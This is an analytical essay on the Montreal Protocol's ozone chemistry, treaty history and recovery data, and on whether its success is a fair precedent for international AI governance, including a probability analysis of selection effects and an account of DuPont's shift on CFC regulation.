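# Was the Montreal Protocol an Easy Case? The Ozone Treaty as a Precedent for Managing AI Risk

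## The ozone problem and the treaty that addressed it

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted on 16 September 1987, is an international treaty that limits, and for most purposes ends, the production of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty, production of the controlled chemicals has nearly stopped, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. People who worry about other global risks from technology, lately including artificial intelligence, often cite this record as a precedent, but how well it supports their case depends on how the treaty achieved these results.

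### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the two in the oxygen people breathe. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, according to *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026), and most of that is between roughly 15 and 35 kilometres above the ground. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units. At ordinary surface temperature and pressure, 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick, according to NOAA (2026), the US government's agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The global average is about 300 units, or three millimetres. This ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

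Chemists working for General Motors developed the first CFC refrigerant in 1928. Refrigerators of the time ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide and other gases that could poison a household when they leaked. CFCs did not burn, were barely toxic and reacted with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, make the bubbles in plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In most of these uses, the CFCs eventually escaped into the air.

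Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after they are released. Their 1974 paper in *Nature*, *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*, starts from the fact that nothing near the ground removes CFCs. The gases do not dissolve in rain, they resist the reactions that clear most pollutants from the lower atmosphere, and the sunlight that reaches the ground cannot break them down. So the wind mixes them around the globe and, over years, carries some of them into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland estimated that the molecules could last 40 to 150 years.

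Higher up, above most of the ozone, the molecules meet short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the surface. This light has enough energy to knock a chlorine atom loose. For CFC-11, one of the commonest of the gases, the reaction is:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight steadily produces at that height, and the two oxygen atoms bond, which frees the chlorine. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy tens of thousands of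 ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, drifts down and leaves the atmosphere in rain. This is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air could threaten the whole ozone layer.

The 1974 cycle implied that ozone would thin gradually over the whole planet, most strongly about 40 kilometres up. It does not by itself explain the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985, because it needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the lower heights where the hole forms. In winter a ring of wind around Antarctica, the polar vortex, encloses air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. According to NOAA, chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that make ozone destruction possible. Reactions on the particles turn stable chlorine compounds back into active ones. When the sun returns in spring,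 chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other instead of with oxygen atoms, and sunlight then frees the chlorine to attack more ozone. The bromine comes largely from halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, and from methyl bromide, a pesticide that also has natural sources.

### The agreements and their cuts

Governments adopted the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer. The convention did not require cuts in any chemical, but it created a legal framework under which later agreements, called protocols, could set binding limits.

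The first and only such protocol followed two and a half years later in Montreal. Developed countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze their consumption of three halons from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could wait ten years longer. Similar limits applied to production, with some allowance for exports to developing countries. "Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports, excluding any chemical used up as raw material for making something else (feedstock).

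A limit on five gases together needs a way to add them up, since a kilogram of one does more harm than a kilogram of another. The negotiators used ozone depletion potential, the ozone that a kilogram of a substance destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. It depends on how much chlorine or bromine a molecule carries and on how much of the gas survives long enough to reach the stratosphere. CFC-11 has the value 1.0 by definition, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of each would therefore have a weighted total of:

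(100 × 1.0) + (100 × 0.8) + (100 × 0.6) = 240 tonnes

The 50% cut would bring this country down to 120 weighted tonnes. It could cut 100 weighted tonnes by giving up all its CFC-11 and the remaining 20 by reducing CFC-113 by 25 tonnes, leaving CFC-115 unchanged. Industry could thus make the cheapest changes first and keep the CFCs it found hardest to replace. The treaty limited halons separately, so no country could trade a cut in CFCs for more halons. The scale also shows why chemical companies looked to HCFCs, close relatives of the CFCs that mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. The most common, HCFC-22, has a value of about 0.055.

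Halving consumption would not have stopped CFCs from accumulating in the atmosphere. CFC-12, the main refrigerant, lasts about 100 years there, so roughly 1% of it disappears each year. In the mid-1980s, new emissions added about 5% a year to the amount already in the air. Half those emissions would still have added about 2.5% a year, more than the 1% being lost. Emissions would have had to fall by around 80% to hold the amount steady, and further to reduce it. The 1987 agreement gave governments more time to act, and its value depended on what they did next.

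The parties tightened the treaty twice in five years. In London in June 1990, they turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, added controls on two widely used solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the CFC phase-out forward by four years and set the first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide. The table shows the schedule for developed countries, omitting small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

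| Date | Agreement | Limits on CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | None | None |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze on halons from 1992 |
| June 1990 | London | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out of halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
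| November 1992 | Copenhagen | 75% cut by 1994, phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out of halons by 1994, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996; first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide |

Developing countries had until 2010 to end their own use of CFCs.

Only twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty in Montreal in September 1987, and 46 governments had signed by the time it came into force on 1 January 1989. By signing, a government only announces that it supports the text and means to join. A state becomes a party, with a legal duty to comply, when it ratifies the treaty or takes an equivalent step. Membership became universal in September 2009, when Timor-Leste joined. The treaty now has 198 parties, including the European Union, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

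Each amendment to the treaty needs its own ratification and binds only the parties that ratify it. The newest, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers HFCs, a family of substitutes that do not deplete ozone but warm the climate. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. Speeding up the timetable for a chemical already under control is simpler because it counts as an adjustment, which binds every party without a new round of ratification. The parties used an adjustment in Copenhagen to bring forward the end date for CFCs.

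### The ozone layer in 2026

When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, said 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Much of the remaining work concerns HCFCs. The parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029 for the fund that helps developing countries comply. They reached no decision on new stations to monitor the controlled gases in regions that have few, mostly in the global South, and they postponed until 2027 a proposal to strengthen licensing and action against illegal trade.

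The atmosphere responds far more slowly than industry does. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 50 years, so about 45% of the amount in the air when emissions end is still there 40 years later. For CFC-12 the figure is 67%. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

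The ozone hole varies a great deal from year to year, so a single season can be misleading, as the last two show. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States, and its peak was about 90% of the record set in 2000.

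Chlorine levels did not rise sharply in between. NOAA scientists attribute the difference to an unusually strong and wide polar vortex, which enlarged the region cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather with the chemical levels of the year 2000 would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. He also noted that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, which is better evidence of healing than its size in any one spring.

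The usual reference for long-term ozone recovery is the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish every four years. According to WMO's summary, the 2022 edition projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the core report is due at the end of the year. In November 2026 NOAA and NASA scientists still expected recovery later this century.

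These dates have been pushed back before. One measure of recovery is the year when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted for the damage they do, will fall back to their 1980 level. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that scientists writing in 2006 expected this in 2049, and that by the 2022 assessment the date had moved to 2066. Part of the 17-year shift reflects better models and revised estimates of how long the gases last. The rest comes from emissions that earlier projections missed or underestimated, including leaks from old equipment and from the production of chemicals for feedstock. Outside the polar regions, ozone itself should recover before 2066, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

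Both of those sources are largely legal. Governments exempted feedstock in the belief that only about 0.5% of it would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) compared a future in which leakage continues at its present, higher rates with one in which it falls to a low level. Continued leakage delayed recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, from 2066 to 2073, with a range of 6 to 11 years. Ending the leaks altogether would bring recovery forward only to 2065, so almost all of the benefit comes from reducing leakage to the rate that the negotiators had assumed. The delay is modest compared with what the treaty has achieved, but it comes from a gap in the rules that parties can use without breaking the treaty.

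### The world without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists estimate what the treaty achieved by running their models with and without its controls and comparing the results. In the best-known of these "world avoided" studies, Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In their simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole lasted all year, and the Arctic also had severe losses. In the 2050s, the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the ozone-destroying chemistry seen at the poles to begin there, and its ozone collapsed within about five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled during summer at northern middle latitudes.

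Those numbers are for a world in which CFC use grew unchecked, so they probably overstate the damage that the treaty alone prevented. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFC spray cans by the early 1980s, before any international limit existed, and it is hard to believe that governments would have let ozone disappear until 2065 without further bans. States would therefore have prevented some of the damage without the treaty, but atmospheric models cannot show how much.

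The assumption matters less over a shorter period. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) modelled the years up to 2013 and found that without controls the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by then. A deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011. Losses over the populated northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

Estimates of lives saved extend much further into the future. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2020) calculated that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those cases lie in the future, and the total, like the 2009 study's results, depends on a comparison with a world in which the chemicals were never controlled. The treaty also benefits the climate, although this was not a subject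 of the Montreal negotiations. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and extra ultraviolet light stunts the plants that take up carbon dioxide. Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that a world without the treaty would have warmed by about an additional 2.5°C by the end of the century, with 1.7°C of that coming from the gases themselves.

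## How the treaty is cited for AI, and the objection that it was the easiest case

Most people who cite the Montreal Protocol in discussions of AI want governments to negotiate an AI treaty. They cite it to answer doubts that states would ever agree to restrict a profitable technology. Critics reply that CFCs were about the easiest case the world could have had. The two sides sometimes argue about different claims, because people use the treaty's success to support claims of very different strength.

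### Who cites the treaty, and in what words

The most prominent example is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public statement that the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that would be prohibited everywhere. The organisers' examples include giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons and deploying one that can replicate itself without human authorisation. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

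On the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers cite the ozone treaty as evidence that such red lines are possible. They write that "history shows that international cooperation on high-stakes risks is entirely achievable" and list agreements from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 to the High Seas Treaty of 2025. They include the Montreal Protocol because it "averted a global environmental catastrophe". They add that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so the 300 signatures are not evidence that every signatory finds the comparison convincing.

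The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, devoted a podcast episode to the comparison in the same month. Its guest was Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who studied the ozone hole in the 1980s and watched the treaty take shape. In the episode notes, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the center's staff call the treaty "the greatest achievement in multilateral coordination on a global crisis" and ask what it can teach people facing "uncontrollable AI". In a newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, they say they want to refute the idea that the course of technology is fixed. They also condense Solomon's lessons into "Three P's": people act on a crisis when it feels personal, perceptible and practical, and institutions follow them.

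Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made an earlier and more drastic proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They want a single international facility to be the only place where anyone may develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. They do not discuss whether this is politically feasible. In their conclusion, they offer the ozone treaty as a precedent, along with the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and an international agreement that let poorer countries produce patented medicines. They write that these cases show countries have come together "in the face of comparable global health or security risks". Miotti has since gone further, calling on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

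Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more careful about what the comparison can show. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, put advanced chips under international monitoring and restrict AI research. He mentioned ozone after nuclear arms control and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He said the measures in his treaty "have been done before to some extent", but that nobody should infer that "it will be totally fine". He wanted the precedents to counter the reaction that regulating AI is a crazy idea. He also listed ways in which AI differs from the earlier cases, including the far greater value of the industry.

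Other writers make similar arguments about other problems, or from other cases. In an article on climate change, CNN (2023) took the treaty's success as proof that governments can deal with global threats if they cooperate. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, write that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Both signed the Global Call. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gave its 2021 award to three people who had helped to identify and mend the ozone hole (Future of Life Institute, *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*, 2021). In *Why the ozone hole is on track to be healed by mid-century*, an institute employee described the episode as potentially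 the first time that humanity had recognised and dealt with a global catastrophic risk.

Few writers treat the ozone treaty as a reason to expect that the world will manage AI. Almost all of those who cite it in discussing AI are calling for action, and they would have little reason to do so if they thought success was likely anyway. One contributor to an online discussion cites it against the claim that states cannot cooperate to avoid dangerous AI, but concludes only that maybe they can.

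### Three uses of one success

Scher uses the treaty as an existence proof, and so does the Center for Humane Technology when it argues against inevitability. An existence proof shows only that something can happen, so a single case is enough, however unusual it was. The end of CFCs is a counterexample to the claim that states cannot jointly give up a profitable technology, but not to the claim that they cannot restrict a technology on which they expect their armies and economies to depend, since no government saw CFCs that way.

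A bolder use treats the treaty as evidence of how often the world manages such risks. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AI that their success rate helps estimate the chances of managing AI risk. The organisers of the Global Call come close to this kind of claim when they write that, faced with catastrophe, "humanity has consistently come together". "Consistently" is a claim about frequency, but the list they give in support contains only agreements they count as successes. Readers cannot work out a rate without also knowing how many attempts failed and how many risks nobody tried to address.

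The treaty can also serve as a template for institutions. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Josephine Schwab proposes making specific measures of AI capability legal conditions for releasing a model, because she thinks the ozone treaty worked by giving policymakers measurable indicators. She also wants any AI agreement to make staying out costly, as the treaty did by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the money and technology that made cooperation under the treaty attractive to developing countries, and suggests similar arrangements for countries or companies that AI safety rules would put at a disadvantage.

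A template has to work in the new setting, and whether it will depends on why it worked in the old one. It can come from an atypical case, or even an unsuccessful one. Someone can also cite the ozone treaty as a precedent without copying its rules. Scher, for example, models his treaty's monitoring body on the International Atomic Energy Agency and takes its inspections on demand from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

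### The simplified story

Many who cite the treaty simplify its history. According to the Center for Humane Technology's episode notes, representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" came to Montreal in 1987 to sign it. Only about two dozen governments signed there. The UN had 159 members that year and has 193 today. The treaty now has 198 parties, which are the UN's members plus the European Union, the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue. The host had given the number of signatory countries as 190, and the centre corrected it to 198 in the notes. MIT's *How the world already prevented far worse warming this century* (2021) is more accurate in saying that "dozens of nations" adopted the treaty.

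The same notes describe the 1987 agreement as one to phase out the chemicals, and CNN lists the fund for developing countries among its features. Both the phase-out and the fund were agreed in London three years later. Hausenloy and his co-authors write that the world moved from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". Their account leaves out the HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, and the limits that the Kigali Amendment later put on HFCs. Stories that start with the discovery of the hole in 1985 and move straight to Montreal two years later also omit the eleven years of research and national spray-can bans before the discovery.

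These errors all make the agreement look faster and more complete than it was, and therefore a better precedent. They can also mislead people about AI, because anyone who believes that the whole world banned CFCs in a single meeting will think that a partial agreement among a few AI powers has failed from the start. In September 1987 the ozone treaty was itself a partial agreement, with few signatories and inadequate cuts. The simplified story hides that the treaty needed time to improve, though whether AI allows as much time is a separate question.

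### The objection, step by step

Critics of the comparison seldom set out their argument in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ozone treaty succeeded because the problem had certain features: few producers, workable substitutes, a leading firm that came to favour regulation, and damage that instruments could show.
2. Few other global risks from technology have these features.
3. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, lacks them.
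4. Therefore, the treaty's success says little about the chance that the world will manage the risks of AI.

The sharpest version of the objection appeared on the EA Forum on 16 September 2024, after Tom Dlal marked the treaty's 37th anniversary by praising it as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A critic replied that people often mistake the treaty for a hopeful sign about "much harder problems" such as climate change, AI and biosecurity, when it is "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve". The critic argued that it was easy because the industry was heavily concentrated, there were very few production plants, and substitutes were easy to adopt.

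The thread also contains two answers to this objection. One is that the treaty "still required a joint decision and international cooperation", and that AI is a concentrated industry too, so governments could pause the handful of companies building frontier models, all in one country, for a while without much difficulty. If this is right, AI shares at least one of the features that supposedly made ozone easy. But a short pause is a much smaller step than permanently ending an industry's main product, and the reply does not mention substitutes. The other answer is that successes are worth studying even where the parallels are weak, because people can underrate how much is possible once the political will exists. This supports using the treaty as an existence proof, which the critic had not disputed.

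In another exchange on the forum, about which risks AI should be compared with, one participant excluded ozone loss from the list of major risks. They argued that substitutes already existed when regulation came, and that governments had needed to regulate only a couple of hundred factories. Someone else objected that a risk is major if it would do great harm when nobody intervenes, however easy it is to prevent. That definition is sensible, and simulations of a world without the treaty suggest that ozone loss meets it. But it does not answer the worry about AI, because a very severe risk can still be easy to remove.

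*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a longer forum post from 2026 on the same question, compares ozone mainly with climate change. It concludes that the treaty succeeded because it had "a relatively straightforward problem", with one group of chemicals made by a few companies in a few countries. But it also credits much of the success to the treaty's design, especially the trade restrictions, which gave every country a strong reason to join. The difference matters for AI because negotiators can't give AI the industrial structure of the CFC business, but they can write trade restrictions into a treaty, even if such rules would be harder to apply to software than to refrigerant.

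People who are sympathetic to the comparison also accept a version of the first premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the treaty as showing what cooperation can do "when certain conditions are met". The conditions it lists are scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements that deal with who gains and who loses. The first two describe the problem governments faced, while the third is something they negotiated. The paper also describes AI as harder to govern than the climate because it moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

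The strength of the argument depends on whether "because" in the first premise means that every feature on the list was necessary or only that the features helped. If all were necessary, a treaty of this kind should fail for any problem that lacks even one of them. Otherwise, a missing feature only makes success less likely. The treaty's own history provides some tests, since it has covered chemicals whose users fought the controls and others that had no ready replacement.

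The claim that such features are rare matters less to the argument than it seems to, because the strength of the comparison depends far more on whether AI has them than on how many other risks do. Rarity matters mainly to someone who wants a first guess about AI before examining it, or who is asking about global risks in general. Even if all three premises are true, they only remove a reason for confidence about AI and give no reason to think that governments will fail.

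### What "easy" and "representative" mean

When people call the ozone problem easy, they may be describing how it looked beforehand, how it looks now, or what it cost, and these can differ greatly. Beforehand, it was what economists call a collective action problem. Each country benefits when the others give up CFCs, whether or not it does so itself, so each is tempted to let the others bear the cost. According to the 2026 forum post, many economists believed before the treaty that countries could not solve such a problem internationally. The post also notes that ozone loss is invisible and builds up slowly, which makes it a poor subject for political campaigns, and that Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed regulation.

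The critic in the 2024 thread was judging in hindsight, writing that ozone "turned out to be" easy to solve. By then everyone knew that the substitutes had worked and that industry had changed sides. Any solved problem looks easier once the solution is known, so people who remove cases from the reference class for that reason will end up removing all the successes. They would then conclude that no problem as hard as AI has ever been solved, whether the world had managed half of its global risks or a tenth. To avoid this mistake, a critic has to rely on features that an informed observer could have seen in the mid-1980s, such as the small number of producers, and not on the leading firm's support for regulation, which nobody could count on until it came.

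Forecasts about AI are made before the outcome is known, so the fair comparison is between how AI looks now and how ozone looked before 1987. If ozone looked hard and governments still dealt with it, then AI's apparent difficulty is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. This does not show that AI also has hidden advantages.

Even when a problem is cheap to solve, the few people who would lose out can delay a solution for years if they are well organised. The forum post gives the example of methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the treaty. Research indicated that farmers could replace it without serious disruption to the market, but growers in the United States lobbied for exemptions and delayed its end by several years. Regulation can also make a problem cheaper to solve, because firms that expect a ban invest in alternatives. If this partly explains why CFCs were cheap to replace, critics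 cannot count all of that low cost as an advantage that governments had at the start.

"Representative" is similarly ambiguous. A case may be representative because its features are common among global risks, because someone chose it without regard to how it ended, or because it resembles AI in the respects that matter. Few industries are as concentrated as CFC production was, so ozone may fail the first test, but if the AI industry is as concentrated, ozone could still be a good guide. Ozone clearly fails the second test, since people cite the treaty because it worked.

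### What a hand-picked success is worth

Choosing a case for its outcome creates a selection effect, and some simple arithmetic shows how large it can be. Suppose that the world has faced 20 independent global risks, and that two people disagree about how often it manages them. One thinks that each risk had a 10% chance of being managed, the other 50%. If p is that chance, all 20 efforts fail with probability (1 − p)²⁰, so the probability of at least one success is:

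1 − (1 − p)²⁰

The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if p = 0.1 and 0.999999 if p = 0.5, so both people would have expected to find one. When a campaigner searches the record and finds a success, that result is only about 1.14 times as likely if the optimist is right as if the other person is. An observer who began with even odds between them should give the optimist a 53% chance of being right.

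Now suppose someone draws one of the 20 risks at random, without knowing how it ended, and finds that the world managed it. The optimist gave this result a 50% chance and the pessimist 10%, so it favours the optimist by five to one. The observer who started at even odds should now be 83% confident that the optimist is right. The success and its history might be the same in both cases, and only the way it came to the observer's attention would differ.

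The size of the effect depends on how many cases the campaigner had to choose from:

| Risks to choose from | Chance of at least one success if each has a 10% chance | The same if each has a 50% chance | Odds in favour of the 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 to 1 |

This gives defenders of the precedent a partial answer. If technology has very rarely created dangers to the whole planet like ozone loss, there were few cases to choose from, and the success counts for more. With five such risks, the observer should move from 50% to about 70%. But a narrow reference class also makes it harder to argue that AI belongs in it.

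The assumption of independence matters too. The same governments and institutions deal with many of these risks, so successes may occur together. In the extreme case, where the world manages either all of the risks or none, success on any one is as informative as success on one chosen at random, and the odds return to five to one. The real world is somewhere between this extreme and full independence, since governments have ended most CFC production but not the growth of greenhouse gases in the air.

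Even a hand-picked success is strong evidence against extreme pessimism. If each of the 20 risks had only a 1% chance of being managed, there would be an 18% chance of finding any success at all. At a 50% chance each, a success would be almost certain, so the ozone treaty favours the 50% rate over the 1% rate by more than five to one. As an existence proof, the treaty rules out a zero chance and counts heavily against a very small one, but it can hardly show whether such risks are managed seldom or often.

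A list of successes is better evidence than a single one, provided that the reader knows how many risks it was drawn from. The Global Call's organisers named five agreements at the launch and now name eight. If these were eight managed risks out of 20, they would be strong evidence against the pessimist's view that only 10% of risks are managed, because that rate would produce eight or more successes only about once in 2,400 times. If the organisers had 80 risks to choose from, the same rate would produce at least eight successes 55% of the time. The entries also have to be real successes. When the campaign began, one reader objected to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined and then violated. The organisers replied that they knew of this problem and had stressed verification and enforcement because of it. Their website still offers the convention as proof that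 hostile states can cooperate. It does prove that they can sign a treaty, but not that they can manage a risk.

Selection by outcome also favours easy problems. Suppose that 5 of the 20 risks are easy, each with an 80% chance of being managed, and 15 are hard, each with a 10% chance. On average, the world will manage 4 easy risks and 1.5 hard ones, so easy risks make up 25% of the total but 73% of the successes (4 out of 5.5). The fact that campaigners chose ozone as an example of success is therefore grounds to suspect that it was an easy case, though finding out whether it was requires looking at the history.

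## A small industry, and why DuPont changed its position

Critics who call ozone an easy case often point first to the small number of companies that made CFCs. The industry was small, though published counts range from fewer than six to a couple of hundred because they measure different things. But it was already concentrated in 1974 and still resisted regulation for about twelve years, so concentration alone cannot explain why DuPont, its largest producer, began supporting a global limit in 1986.

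### What the different counts measure

The industry had "fewer than half a dozen" major producers, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont written with help from company officials. The producers were large chemical companies, such as DuPont in the United States and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, with the money and skill to develop substitutes.

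Other counts include smaller firms. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that thirteen producers founded two joint programmes in late 1987 and early 1988 to test whether possible CFC substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. The programmes had seventeen members by the mid-1990s. Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, told a journalist in 1988 that 38 companies made CFCs worldwide. "You can put them all in one room," he said. The journalist later quoted the passage in a comment on Roger Pielke's newsletter.

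The couple of hundred factories mentioned in the forum debate must be individual plants rather than companies, since no count of producing companies comes near that number. Two hundred plants would be about five for each of Winsemius's 38 companies. That is plausible, because CFCs were cheap to buy but expensive to transport, so producers built plants near their large markets.

These figures don't include the users of CFCs. In the United States alone, about 5,000 companies at 375,000 locations produced or used CFCs in 1988, according to the encyclopedia article *Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs)*. Governments did not have to inspect most of them, because a limit on production restricts the supply to every user.

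| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Major producers | Maxwell and Briscoe |
| 13, later 17 | Producers in the joint testing programmes | Falkner |
| 38 | All companies making CFCs in 1988 | Winsemius |
| A couple of hundred | Factories, probably production plants | Participant in a forum debate |
| About 5,000 | US companies making or using CFCs in 1988 | *Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs)* |

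In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. But CFCs brought in only 2% of the company's revenue in 1987, at below-average profit margins, according to Falkner. For Hoechst, the largest West German producer, the share was 0.5% of an annual turnover of about 40 billion marks. Both companies could survive giving up CFCs, unlike a firm that made nothing else. The usual list of reasons ozone was an easier problem omits this diversification, but it may have mattered as much as the number of producers.

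### From the 1975 pledge to the phase-out

In 1972, before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone, DuPont invited other producers to discuss where the gases went, and the industry then paid for university research. After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more results.

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont did not define "credible" or "significant", so it could decide for itself when the evidence was strong enough.

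Some customers began dropping CFCs before the government required it. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A federal ban on most CFC spray cans came later in the decade and left American producers with more capacity than they needed. CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that the ban cost US producers 20% of the world market, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

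DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its controls beyond spray cans and eventually ban CFCs altogether. To oppose the plan, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users.

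The pressure soon eased. New reports from the US National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Richard Heckert, the company's chairman later in the decade, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

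The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue, and DuPont's own production figures were also worrying. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in spray cans, and the company expected CFC use to keep growing by several per cent a year. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began testing how this growth would affect the ozone layer, using atmospheric models like those in a WMO report from the previous year. Almost every scenario produced significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

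DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a change of position before announcing its own in September 1986. It now supported an international limit on CFCs, but this was a modest concession. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years for the move to substitutes, while EPA wanted a phase-out within 10. The company eventually supported the 50% cut in the Montreal agreement.

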